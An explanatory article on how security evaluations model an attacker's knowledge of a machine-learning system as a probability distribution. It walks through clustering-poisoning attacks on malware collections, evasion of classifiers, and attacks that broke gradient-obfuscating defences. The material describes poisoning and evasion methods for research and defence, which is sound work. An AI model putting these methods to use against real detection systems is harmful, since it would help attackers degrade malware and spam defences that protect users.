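# Modelling an attacker's knowledge as a probability distribution in machine-learning security evaluation

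## What a security evaluation assumes about an attacker

A security evaluation of a machine-learning system estimates how badly the system would perform if somebody set out to make it fail. In ordinary testing, developers hold back part of their data, count the system's errors on it, and assume that future data will be similar. An attacker who deliberately changes the data breaks this assumption, so evaluators have to simulate attacks, which requires deciding what the attacker knows about the system. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, proposed representing this knowledge as a probability distribution, in which the attacker gives each of many possible systems a probability of being the real one.

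Their main practical example is malicious software, or malware. Analysts collect it in bulk, often with honeypots (machines deliberately left with known weaknesses so that malware will infect them) or from services such as VirusTotal, where anyone can submit a file. They then run a clustering algorithm, which sorts the samples into groups by similarity without using labels. The groups help them write signatures, which are patterns of network traffic that defenders can use to recognise a whole family of malware. But an attacker can submit files too, and a few well-chosen ones may spoil the groups and any signatures that depend on them.

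In each of five runs, Biggio and colleagues drew 475 malware samples at random from a set of 1,000 and described each by six numbers about its web traffic, such as how many requests it sent and how long the addresses were. They grouped the samples by single-linkage clustering, which treats the distance between two groups as the distance between their two closest members. The method merges groups step by step into a tree, which the analyst cuts at some height to get the final groups. The simulated attacker could add up to 25 samples, about 5% of the data. Samples placed at random left the original groups unchanged, because the algorithm put each added sample in a group of its own. Samples placed in the gap between two groups acted as bridges and changed the whole grouping. With the best placement method, the most fragmented of the original groups was split across 2.76 final groups on average,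 compared with exactly 1 under random placement.

Both attackers could use 25 samples. To find the gaps, an attacker had to know which samples the analysts already held, which six numbers they computed, that they used single linkage, and where they cut the tree. The simulated attacker knew all of this. A real attacker would probably know some of it, and the experiment does not show how much of the damage they could still do.

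The threat is real. AVID (2023), a public database of weaknesses in AI systems, has an entry on VirusTotal in which someone used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants of a ransomware file. Some of the variants would not run but were still counted as members of the same ransomware family. The entry is evidence that outsiders can get junk into a shared collection, though it does not record what this person knew about any downstream system. Biggio, Rieck and colleagues (2014), in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, attacked Malheur, an open-source tool for grouping malware by behaviour, and found that 3% of crafted samples could completely subvert the grouping. Systems that learn from labelled examples are also vulnerable. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, added disguised malware with false labels to a classifier's training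 data. At only 0.5% of that data, it raised the evasion rate, the share of malicious files that got past the retrained classifier, from 26.1% to 92.8%. That result assumes an attacker who can make every one of those labels wrong, which requires much more than the ability to upload a file.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

Assumptions of this sort are easy to make without noticing. To bring them into the open, evaluators describe the attacker under four headings.

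The goal is what the attacker counts as success. An attacker may want to slip a malicious item past the system while everything else runs normally (an integrity violation), make the system useless to its owners (an availability violation), or extract private information from it. The attack may concern a few particular items or any item. For the malware case, Biggio and colleagues chose an availability violation and scored it by comparing the grouping before and after the attack and measuring how many pairs of samples were together in one and apart in the other. They also considered an attacker who wants to hide certain samples inside an existing group and leave the rest undisturbed. That goal needs a different score, which changes the best attack.

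Capability covers what the attacker can do, regardless of what they know. In the malware experiment, the attacker could add up to 25 samples but could not alter anyone else's. Outside the laboratory, attackers usually face a further limit because their malware must still do its harm after they alter it. An attacker can have knowledge without capability, or capability without knowledge. For example, an employee might know every file in the collection but be unable to add one, while a stranger might upload thousands of files without knowing what the analysts measure.

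The attacker's strategy is the attack that, judging from what they know, best serves their goal among those they can carry out. Evaluators assume a rational attacker and treat finding this attack as an optimisation problem, which in its general form means maximising the attacker's expected gain. They often cannot solve it exactly. Biggio and colleagues, for example, had no formula to predict how the groups would change when a sample arrived, so they tested only a handful of promising gaps at each step. A better search might have found a more damaging attack with the same knowledge.

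Poisoning attacks alter the data a system learns from, while evasion attacks alter an input to an already trained system so that its output is wrong. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, illustrate both with a detector of malicious PDF files. A poisoner adds harmless PDFs that share features with malicious ones to the training set, so the detector learns to treat those features as innocent. An evader sends trial PDFs to the trained detector to discover which features it uses to detect malware, then redesigns the malicious file to avoid them. Clustering has no separate stage at which a trained system judges new inputs, so an attacker who wants to change its output has to tamper with the data being grouped.

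### The four objects of knowledge

Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into four parts: the data, the feature space (the measurements that turn each item into numbers), the algorithm, and the algorithm's parameters (the settings it starts with). The attacker may know any of these fully, partly or not at all, and knowing one does not imply knowing another. The table gives possible examples for the malware case.

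| Object | Known fully | Known in part | Not known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The attacker holds the same 475 samples as the analysts | The attacker holds some of them, or others from a similar honeypot | The attacker has no samples |
| Feature space | The attacker can compute all six traffic measurements | The attacker can compute four of the six | The attacker cannot tell whether the analysts measure traffic or program code |
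| Algorithm | The attacker knows that it is single linkage and how the analysts cut the tree | The attacker knows that it builds a tree, but not how it measures distance | The attacker has no idea of the method |
| Parameters | The attacker has the analysts' configuration | The attacker knows the default settings, but not whether the analysts kept them | The attacker knows none of the settings |

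The samples from a similar honeypot are an example of a surrogate, a dataset or model that the attacker builds to stand in for the unknown one. Surrogate malware is not hard to find. In their Malheur study, Biggio and colleagues point to publicly available malware blacklists, and Košťál and Jureček started with a collection that came entirely from public repositories. Features can be even easier to discover. Malheur is open source, so anyone can read what it measures, although a particular user's settings may still be private.

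Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a review of the field's first decade, argue that an attacker's knowledge of the data and features is never zero. An attacker knows at least what task the system performs, and can guess from this roughly what data it learned from. They must also have some idea of which changes could matter. If a malware detector watches programs run, adding code that never executes will not affect it, and an attacker who does not realise this will fail.

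Some researchers add to this list of four. For classifiers, Biggio and his co-authors add a fifth object, the feedback an attacker can get by submitting queries and reading the answers. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) add knowledge of the test data, meaning the particular items the attacker wants the system to get wrong. Some poisoning attacks work only on items chosen in advance, and Cinà, Grosse and colleagues found that earlier papers had not mentioned this requirement explicitly.

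Many papers summarise what they assume about the attacker's knowledge with the labels white-box, black-box and grey-box. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to query it. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, and authors disagree about where that category ends. Biggio and Roli call an attacker with surrogate data and a known algorithm grey-box, while Cinà and colleagues classify attacks built on surrogates as black-box.

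### Probability, expected value and entropy

Describing partial knowledge more precisely requires three ideas from probability theory. A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, which add up to 1. For a fair die, the outcomes are the six faces, and each has probability 1/6.

An expected value is an average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The expected value of a roll of a fair six-sided die is 3.5, a number that no single roll can produce. Expected values are useful for comparing choices before the outcome is known. If a game pays £10 when a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, it is worth £5 a turn on average with a fair coin, and £9 with a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. An attacker who is unsure which system they face can rate an attack in the same way, by averaging its success over the systems they think possible.

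Entropy is a number that says how spread out a distribution is. To calculate it in bits, multiply each probability by its logarithm to base 2, add up the results and change the sign:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has about 2.58 bits because it has more equally likely outcomes. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. Similarly, an attacker who thinks eight configurations of a system are equally likely has 3 bits of uncertainty, which falls to zero if the attacker becomes certain of the right one.

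### From a taxonomy to a distribution

Researchers gradually came to describe knowledge this way. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks by whether they influence training, the kind of security violation, and how specific the target is, but not by what the attacker knows. They considered it standard practice to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and questioned how much a defender gains by keeping the training data secret. *The Security of Machine Learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) later used the framework to survey the attacks published by then.

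Meanwhile, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, much the same Berkeley group, used a probability distribution in one special case. Their 2008 paper, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, considers an attacker who sends emails that the victim's filter will learn from as spam, so that it starts to block legitimate mail. They represented the attacker's knowledge as the probability of each word appearing in the victim's next legitimate email, and looked for the attack that maximises that email's expected spam score. An attacker who knows nothing about the email should include every possible word, in practice a whole dictionary, while one who knows it exactly needs only the words it contains. To test partial knowledge, they simulated an attacker who guesses each word of the target email with a fixed probability. When that probability was 30%, the attack changed how the filter classified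 60% of the targets, though there were only 20. The attacker in this model is uncertain about a single email but not about the filter.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) made knowledge a separate part of the attacker model and divided it into knowledge of the algorithm, the feature space and the data. They followed Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They also warned that an evaluator who assumes the attacker knows everything may be too pessimistic. To test how much information helps, they compared three attackers who inject extra traffic into a network to blind its anomaly detector. One knew nothing about the existing traffic, another could see the volume on the link where they injected traffic, and the third knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic.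 Huang and colleagues acknowledged that no real attacker could have this third kind of knowledge, but used it to find the limits of the attack. The attacker who saw a single link could raise the detector's miss rate from 3.67% to 28% by adding 10% to the average traffic.

Other evaluators assumed the worst. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave their attacker the actual training data. They admitted that this is generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst-case analysis. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (online 2013, in print April 2014), Biggio, Fumera and Roli criticized earlier authors for discussing the attacker's knowledge only qualitatively, mostly as the application required. They divided that knowledge into five components, including feedback, and built a what-if analysis around them. Before releasing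 a system, its designers would suppose an attacker with a certain goal, knowledge and capability, simulate the attack, and measure the damage.

This scheme lists the items of knowledge an evaluator should specify, but it cannot express that an attacker thinks one algorithm likelier than another or has narrowed the settings down to a few candidates. In their 2013 clustering paper, Biggio and colleagues filled this gap by placing a probability distribution over all the combinations of data, features, algorithm and parameters that the attacker considers possible. They used the distribution's entropy to indicate the attacker's level of uncertainty.

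## Knowledge space, distribution and expected gain

In their 2013 clustering paper, Biggio and colleagues reduce the attacker's problem to one line:

maximise E_{θ∼μ}[g(A′; θ)], with A′ in Ω(A)

Of the attacks they are able to carry out, the attacker picks the one that would do best on average across the systems they think possible. A′ stands for an attack, which in the malware case is a set of samples to submit. E is an expected value, and the θ∼μ after it means that the average is over possible systems θ, weighted by the probabilities μ.

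### The symbols one by one

The knowledge space, Θ, is the set of all systems the attacker considers possible. Each element θ fully describes one system's data, features, algorithm and settings. Descriptions that differ in a single malware sample are separate elements, so Θ can be enormous even when the attacker is sure of nearly everything. In the malware experiment, if an attacker had all 1,000 samples but did not know which 475 the analysts held, the number of possible datasets would have about 300 digits. One element, written θ0, is the true system.

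The attacker's distribution, μ, gives each element a probability. If the list of systems is finite, the expected gain of an attack is a sum over them:

Σ μ(θ) g(A′; θ)

An attacker with no doubts puts all the probability on θ0, and the sum shrinks to g(A′; θ0).

The capability set, Ω(A), contains every attack the attacker can make from A, their initial set of malicious samples. Biggio and colleagues define it differently for their two attackers. The attacker who wants to disrupt the clustering starts with no samples, because the added samples serve no other purpose, and may add up to m points anywhere inside a box that limits each feature. The attacker who wants to hide certain samples starts with those samples and may move each by at most a fixed distance.

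The gain function, g(A′; θ), scores an attack as if θ were the real system. If the attacker wants to disrupt the grouping, the gain measures how much the attack changes which pairs of samples are grouped together, using the data in θ. Each grouping is a table Y with a row for each original sample, a column for each group, and a 1 wherever a sample belongs to a group. Multiplying Y by its transpose gives a second table, YYᵀ, which has a 1 for every pair of samples in the same group. The gain is the distance between YYᵀ before the attack and YYᵀ after it. If the attacker wants to hide samples, they have a target grouping in mind, and the gain is minus the distance between that grouping and the one they get, so it is at most zero.

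Because g depends on θ, the same 25 files may bridge the gaps between groups in one collection but fall in the middle of a group in another, where they do no harm. If an attack did equally well against every possible system, knowing which one was real would not help the attacker.

Keeping μ and Ω separate lets an evaluator vary one while holding the other fixed. If an insider with 25 samples does more damage than a stranger with five, the comparison does not show whether the insider's knowledge or the extra samples made the difference. If both have 25 samples, any difference in damage comes from what they know. Biggio and colleagues therefore advise, in their work on support vector machines, repeating an evaluation at different levels of knowledge, capability, or both.

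The separation is not perfect. Gubri (2018) points out in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression* that a capability can supply knowledge, as when an attacker can query the defender's model and see its answers. The formula cannot represent this, because μ is fixed before the attacker chooses. Ω can also depend on what the attacker knows. In their Malheur study, Biggio and colleagues describe the possible attacks as lists of features in Malheur's format, which makes sense only if the attacker knows that format. For an attacker who is unsure of the features, Ω would have to contain actual files, and each θ would convert those files into different numbers.

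### Two systems and three attacks

Suppose an attacker knows everything about a malware collection except what the analysts measure. They use either system 1, which measures each sample's web traffic, or system 2, which measures what each sample does to the infected machine. The attacker can submit 25 samples and has thought of three attacks. Attack a puts all 25 in the gaps between the traffic groups, attack b puts them all in the gaps between the behaviour groups, and attack c divides them between the two kinds of gap. The gains below are invented, and p is the probability the attacker gives to system 1.

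| Attack | Gain against system 1 | Gain against system 2 | Expected gain at p = 0.2 | Expected gain at p = 0.5 | Expected gain at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 | **7** |
| b | 0 | 8 | **6.4** | 4 | 2.4 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** | 6 |

The expected gains are 10p for attack a, 8(1 − p) for b, and 6 for c. If the attacker thinks the two systems are equally likely (p = 0.5), c has the highest expected gain, although an attacker who knew which system was real would never choose it. Attack a is best when p is above 0.6, and b is best when p is below 0.25. Between those values the attacker chooses c, so a clue that moved p from 0.5 to 0.55 would not change the choice.

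The expected gain of the best attack, plotted against p, falls from 8 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.25, stays flat until p = 0.6, and then rises to 10 at p = 1. This shape is a general property of such problems, known from quantitative information flow, a field that measures how much a system's outputs reveal about a secret. Researchers there use almost the same formula, with the secret in place of θ and the adversary's guess in place of A′, and call the best expected gain the g-vulnerability. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* (2017) records that the g-vulnerability is always a continuous and convex function of the probabilities, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the curve.

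Information therefore never lowers the attacker's expected gain on average, if they interpret it correctly. An attacker at p = 0.5 who could find out which system was real before choosing would gain 10 half the time and 8 the other half, an average of 9. Without that information, the most they can expect is 6, so the information is worth 3.

### What the average takes for granted

At p = 0.7, attack a has the highest expected gain, but three times in ten it gains nothing. An attacker who has only one try may prefer the guaranteed gain of 6 from attack c. Biggio and colleagues maximise expected gain, which models a risk-neutral attacker, one who values a gamble at exactly its average gain.

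An evaluator can model a more cautious attacker by changing g. If the attacker values each gain at its square root, so that each extra unit of damage matters less than the last, a is the best choice only above p = 0.775, and b only below about 0.13. The evaluator can also change how gains are averaged. Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, study an adversary who applies a function to each gain, averages the results, and then applies the function's inverse to the average. With the square root as that function, attack a is worth 4.9 at p = 0.7 instead of 7, and c is still worth 6.

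Gubri's attacker chooses a probability of success, α, and looks for the smallest change to an input that will fool the defender's classifier with at least that probability, rather than maximising average gain. In a test on a spam filter, the change needed for one email grew steeply as α approached 1. In the two-system example, an attacker who counts any gain of 5 or more as success would always choose c, because it succeeds against both systems.

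Effort can also affect the attacker's choice, but only if g includes it. In *Adversarial classification* (2018), the attacker maximises expected value net of the attack's cost. If attack c took more work to prepare than the others, and this reduced its value by 2 units, it would be worth only 4. At p = 0.5 the attacker would then choose a, which is worth 5.

A more serious problem is that μ may be wrong. Suppose the analysts measure each sample's program code, which the attacker never considered. The attacker chooses c, expects a gain of 6, and may get nothing. This can also happen when Θ includes the real system. An attacker who puts p at 0.7 will choose a and expect a gain of 7, but will get nothing if the real system is system 2.

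Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025), in *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, propose using two distributions to deal with this problem. One is the adversary's belief, which guides the choice of action. The other is a baseline, as close to the truth as the analyst can get, against which to measure success. In their example, a company answers yes-or-no queries about a health database with a program that, to protect patients, gives the true answer only two times in three. Suppose the true answer is no but the program outputs yes. An adversary who began with no opinion now believes yes with probability 2/3, guesses yes, and is wrong. The company then adds a second step that always passes on a no but turns half of the yeses into noes, and this time the output is no. A second adversary, who sees only this output, believes no with probability 5/9, guesses no,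 and is right. Judged by the adversaries' own beliefs, the second step has made the secret safer, because the chance of a correct guess has fallen from 2/3 to 5/9, even though the guess has actually gone from wrong to right.

The same division applies to a learning system, where the evaluator usually knows the true θ0 exactly because the system is their own. The evaluator can use μ to find the attack that this attacker would choose, and then score that attack against θ0, since the expected gain is only the attacker's forecast.

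The formula also requires μ to be one distribution over whole systems, because the parts of a system constrain one another. Suppose a spam filter was trained on one of two equally likely datasets, and each would produce different weights. There are then two possible systems, each with probability 1/2. An evaluator who assigned probabilities to the data and the weights separately and multiplied them would get four systems with probability 1/4 each, including two that pair a dataset with weights it could not have produced.

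In clustering, too, knowing some parts of the system can reveal others. In the malware experiment, Biggio and colleagues tried every cut of the original clustering tree that gave between 2 and 25 groups, and kept the one with the best score for compact, well-separated groups. Anyone who knows the samples, the features and this rule can work out which cut they chose.

Gubri models the dependence of the parameters on the model type directly, with one distribution over the type of model and another over its fitted parameters given the type. An attacker who knows the training data and the full specification of the model can train an exact copy, so no uncertainty about the parameters remains. The specification has to include the fitting method. When Gubri fitted an unregularised logistic regression to the same spam data with two standard methods, both versions classified just under 93% of new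 emails correctly, but one weight was −48.08 in the first and −3.07 in the second.

### Average gain or worst-case gain

An attacker may have no sensible way to assign probabilities. They could then drop μ, keep only the set Θ, and judge each attack by the system against which it does worst:

maximise min_{θ in Θ} g(A′; θ)

In the example, attacks a and b each have a worst-case gain of 0, while c has a worst-case gain of 6, so the cautious attacker chooses c whatever the value of p. An attacker who maximises expected gain also chooses c when p is between 0.25 and 0.6. At p = 0.9, that attacker chooses a, which has an expected gain of 9. The cautious attacker still chooses c, giving up 3 units of expected gain to avoid a one-in-ten chance of gaining nothing.

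"Worst case" here means the worst case for the attacker, whereas security papers often use the term for an attacker with perfect knowledge, which is the worst case for the defender. In the example, a perfectly informed attacker gains 10 or 8, depending on the system, and the cautious attacker gains 6.

The cautious rule doesn't require probabilities, but it makes the choice of which systems to include in Θ much more important. For example, Θ might also include a third system, with a probability of one in a thousand, against which a, b and c all fail. If a fourth attack gains 1 against every system, the cautious attacker will switch to it, giving up nearly 5 units of expected gain to guard against a system that is almost certainly not the target. An attacker who maximizes expected gain, and splits the remaining probability evenly between the first two systems, would still choose c.

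*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) applies the worst-case rule to an attacker who knows several classifiers in full but not which of them the defender will use. It treats the problem as a game in which one side picks the classifier and the other picks the attack, and shows that the attacker may need to choose at random. Without attack c, attacks a and b would each guarantee a gain of zero, but an attacker who played a with probability 4/9 and b with probability 5/9 would expect a gain of about 4.4 against either system. Randomising never helps an attacker who maximises expected gain under a fixed μ, since a mixture of attacks cannot have a higher expected gain than the best attack in it.

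To compare the two rules, Perdomo and Singer trained five linear classifiers to tell apart handwritten 0s, 1s and 2s. They blanked out a different random three quarters of the pixels for each classifier, so that the five relied on different parts of the image. When they treated the classifiers as equally likely and found the best single change to each image, the average accuracy of the five fell to 12%, but at least one classifier was still right on 30% of the images. The best randomised attack under the worst-case rule left the average accuracy 1.4 points higher, at 13.4%, but lowered the accuracy of the best classifier for each image by 13.2 points, to 16.8%.

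Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, report a bigger advantage for planning for the worst case. They attacked four digit classifiers at once. Under one limit on the size of the changes, an attack that weighted all four equally fooled every classifier on 48% of the images, while their worst-case attack did so on 90%. The worst-case attack also did better on average, cutting the classifiers' mean accuracy to about 4%, compared with 19% for the equal-weight attack. That could not have happened if the equal-weight attack had maximised average success. It instead optimised the average of a loss function, which is easier, and spent too little effort on the two classifiers that were hardest to fool. The result is therefore weak evidence against expected gain as a decision rule, but good evidence that g has to measure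 what the attacker wants.

Wang and colleagues also connect the two rules. For any given attack, the distribution that produces the lowest average gain puts all its probability on the system where the attack does worst. A cautious attacker therefore behaves as if an opponent will see the attack and then choose μ. Wang and colleagues penalise this opponent for moving μ away from equal weights. The attacker follows the worst-case rule if there is no penalty and maximises the plain average if the penalty is very large.

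An attacker in the two-system example may also have partial knowledge of p. If they know only that p lies between 0.5 and 0.8, they can count on an expected gain of at least 5 from attack a and 6 from attack c, so a cautious attacker will choose c. If they can narrow the range to between 0.65 and 0.8, the expected gain from a is at least 6.5 and a becomes the better choice.

### What the 2013 paper solved

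Biggio and colleagues state the problem for any μ but solve it only for perfect knowledge, which requires no averaging. They leave limited knowledge to future work and suggest judging attacks made with less knowledge by how close they come to the damage a perfectly informed attacker can do. In their Malheur study a year later, they restate the general formula and again solve only the perfect-knowledge case.

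The general case needs far more computation. One method in the 2013 paper reruns the clustering for each gap where a new sample might go. The malware data began with about nine groups, which means eight gaps and eight runs to place the first sample. An attacker who thought 100 such systems possible would have up to 800 gaps, because the gaps lie in different places in different systems. They would have to test each gap against all 100 systems, so placing the first sample would take up to 80,000 runs.

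## Perfect knowledge: all probability on one system

An attacker with perfect knowledge has no doubt about which system they face, and is right. Their distribution μ is a Dirac measure, a probability distribution that puts all its probability on a single point, and the point is the true system θ0. Every other system has probability zero, so only one term of the expected gain survives:

E_{θ∼μ}[g(A′; θ)] = 1 × g(A′; θ0) + 0 × (gains against all other systems) = g(A′; θ0)

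The attacker simply looks for the attack in Ω(A) with the highest gain against θ0.

Perfect knowledge also makes the scale of g less important. With only one system, the attacker does not average gains, so any rescaling that keeps the attacks in the same order leaves the best attack unchanged. When the attacker averages over several systems, replacing each gain with its square root can change which attack is best.

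### Two attacks on a clustering

Biggio and colleagues work out the perfect-knowledge problem for both of their attackers. Let D be the original data, f the clustering algorithm, and C = f(D) the grouping it produces without an attack. The attacker who wants to disrupt the grouping adds samples A′, and the algorithm clusters everything together. Write f_D for the resulting grouping of the original samples alone, ignoring the added ones. The poisoning problem is then:

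maximise d(C, f_D(D ∪ A′)), with A′ containing at most m samples inside the permitted box

The distance d compares the tables of pairs, YYᵀ before the attack and Y′Y′ᵀ after it:

d(Y, Y′) = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖_F

The F stands for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the table's squared entries. Suppose four samples start in two groups of two, and an attack merges them into one group. Four pairs of samples that were in different groups are now in the same one. Each pair appears twice in the table, once in each order, so eight entries change and the distance is √8, or about 2.83.

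This distance is the square root of twice the number of changed pairs, although Biggio and colleagues describe it as the number itself. The best attack is the same either way, but the difference matters when reading results. In their Malheur study, they interpret a distance of 250 among 329 samples as 250 changed pairs. By their own formula, it means 31,250 changed pairs, or 58% of all pairs.

For the attacker who wants to hide a set of samples A, the target grouping Cᵗ puts them inside an existing group and leaves the original samples where they were. This attacker's gain is highest when the distance from the target is smallest, which gives the obfuscation problem:

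minimise d(Cᵗ, f(D ∪ A′)), moving each sample in A by at most d_max

### The 2013 experiments

Biggio and colleagues built their poisoning attacks greedily, one sample at a time. If the clustering currently has k groups, the cut has severed k − 1 links in the tree. They considered one candidate sample in the middle of each severed link, where it might act as a bridge, and chose among the candidates in three ways:

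- Bridge (Best) reruns the clustering with each candidate and keeps the one that does the most damage.
- Bridge (Hard) saves time by assuming that a candidate will merge the two groups on either side of it.
- Bridge (Soft) also avoids rerunning the clustering, but gives each sample a probability of belonging to each group. This gives some credit to bridges that need several samples to complete.

For comparison, they also placed samples at random, either taking the first random point or picking the best of k − 1.

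After each added sample, the algorithm could choose a new number of groups. To find the least damage each attack would cause, the experimenters made it choose the cut that kept the original samples as close as possible to their original grouping. A real algorithm could not do this, because it would not have the attack-free grouping to compare against.

They ran each experiment five times on three kinds of data. The first was an artificial two-dimensional set shaped like two bananas, with 80 points in four groups, to which the attacker could add 20 points (20% of the total). The second was the malware collection, with the same limit of 25 added samples (5%). The third contained 330 images of each of the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 6, each described by 784 pixel values, and the attacker could add ten images (1%). The table shows the average number of final groups that contained pieces of the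 most fragmented original group.

| Placement of samples | Banana-shaped data (20%) | Malware (5%) | Digits (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random (Best) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bridge (Best) | 2.40 | 1.49 | 33.9 |
| Bridge (Hard) | 3.75 | 2.41 | 34.0 |
| Bridge (Soft) | 3.85 | 2.76 | 33.9 |

The attacks mostly split groups up. Once a bridge joins two groups, the algorithm can separate them again only by cutting the tree lower, which splits other groups too. The banana-shaped data went from four groups to between 7 and 14, and the malware from about nine to between 20 and 25 under the two most damaging methods. The digits went from three groups to 100 as soon as the attacker controlled 0.2% of the data, or about two images. The experimenters had capped the number of groups at 100, so the figure of 34 pieces mostly reflects the cap, and the fragmentation might have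 been worse without it.

Random points failed on the digits, as they had on the malware, because a random point in 784 dimensions is far from all the data. But random placement is a poor model of a partly informed attacker, who could at least aim for gaps in similar data.

In the obfuscation experiment, the attacker had 100 images of the digit 3 and wanted to hide them among the 6s. When the attacker could move each image a distance of about 3 to 4, the algorithm produced the three groups the attacker wanted, and the altered images still looked like 3s.

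The Malheur study used the same bridging methods on a real tool, but the attacker could only add behaviour to a malware sample, not remove it. On the tool's original data, 2% of poisoning samples reduced 40 groups to five, and 5% merged everything into one. On a newer collection the attack stalled because the best available bridges were too far from the samples they had to connect. The attacker in these tests knew the cutoff distance at which the tool stops merging groups. Biggio and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could guess a low value and make up for the missing knowledge by adding more samples.

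### Why perfect knowledge gives an upper bound

Evaluators who assume perfect knowledge usually want to find the most damage that any attacker could do. A short proof justifies this assumption. It uses V(θ), the highest gain that any attack in Ω can achieve against system θ.

Suppose an attacker with limited knowledge chooses some attack B. Whatever their reasons, B is one of the attacks in Ω, so its gain against the true system cannot be higher than the maximum:

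g(B; θ0) ≤ V(θ0)

This step does not depend on μ at all. It holds for attackers who are mistaken, cautious or just lucky.

A second version compares averages. Since g(B; θ) ≤ V(θ) for every θ, averaging both sides over μ preserves the inequality. It holds for every B, including the one with the highest expected gain, so:

max over B of E[g(B; θ)] ≤ E[max over B of g(B; θ)]

On the left, the attacker chooses before learning which system is real, and on the right they choose afterwards. In the two-system example at even odds, the left side is 6 and the right side is 9.

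The bound applies to the damage an attacker actually does, but the damage they expect can exceed V(θ0) if μ is wrong.

The proof requires that both attackers have the same capability set and that θ include everything that affects the gain. Suppose the analysts discard unusual files before clustering, but the evaluator's θ includes only the data, features, algorithm and settings. The attacker with supposedly perfect knowledge may then design 25 samples that the filter discards. An attacker who knows about the filter but has only a rough idea of the data could do better.

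### When measured results break the bound

V(θ0) is the gain of the best possible attack, while an experiment measures the gain of the best attack the experimenter found. If the search for attacks is imperfect, an attacker who knows less can achieve a higher gain than the one measured.

The 2013 results show that the search was imperfect. Bridge (Best) tested the true effect of every candidate, yet Bridge (Soft), with the same knowledge and the same number of samples, did more damage to the malware groups by planning further ahead. In the obfuscation experiment, the attacker's results got worse when d_max rose above 4. With an exact search, raising this limit could not hurt the attacker, who could still choose smaller moves. But the method moved every 3 as far towards its nearest 6 as the limit allowed. Beyond a distance of 4, the images that had bridged the two digits moved too close to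 the 6s, and the algorithm could separate the digits again.

Biggio and colleagues nevertheless call their worst-case analysis an upper bound on the damage. Their theoretical problem does define an upper bound, but their measurements are better read as a lower bound, because an attacker with perfect knowledge can do at least this much damage. The generous rule for cutting the tree also supports this reading, since any other rule would leave the original samples at least as far from their original groups.

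A clearer violation comes from image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences against evasion whose designers had tested them, or claimed they were robust, against attackers with full access. Such attackers normally follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image most increases the classifier's error. One defence encoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, which left no useful gradient to follow. Its designers' own white-box attack left the classifier 80% accurate, but images made to fool a different model, without using this one, cut its accuracy to 67%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%.

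The 80% figure reflected a weakness in the attack. Seven of the nine defences relied on this kind of effect, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh partly. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore treat a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign that the white-box search has failed.

Evaluators can make sure that their own results respect the bound by adding every attack from their limited-knowledge tests to the fully informed attacker's list of candidates and counting the most successful attack on each input. The fully informed attacker then does at least as well as the limited-knowledge attackers in those tests. But the result may still be far below V(θ0) if all the attacks on the list are weak.

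### Systems that make random choices

Some systems make random choices each time they run, so an attacker can know everything about the system and still not know what it will do next. Let r stand for the random draws, and h for the gain under one particular draw. If θ0 includes the probabilities of the draws but not their values, then:

g(A′; θ0) = E_r[h(A′; θ0, r)]

The Dirac measure removes the average over systems, but an average over the system's random draws remains. This matches Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's definition of a white-box attacker, who knows the distribution of the randomness but not the values drawn.

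Their method for attacking such systems came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced expectation over transformation to make objects that would fool a classifier from many angles and under different lighting. The method searches for the change that works best on average over a chosen distribution of transformations. At each step, it samples several transformations, computes the gradient under each, and updates the change using the average gradient. They used it to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

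In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used expectation over transformation to attack defences that randomise their inputs. One defence resized each image to a random size and added a random border. Its designers had tested it against an attacker who prepared for a small, fixed set of sizes and borders, and it kept 32.8% accuracy. They said that preparing for many more would be computationally impossible. The method reduced accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

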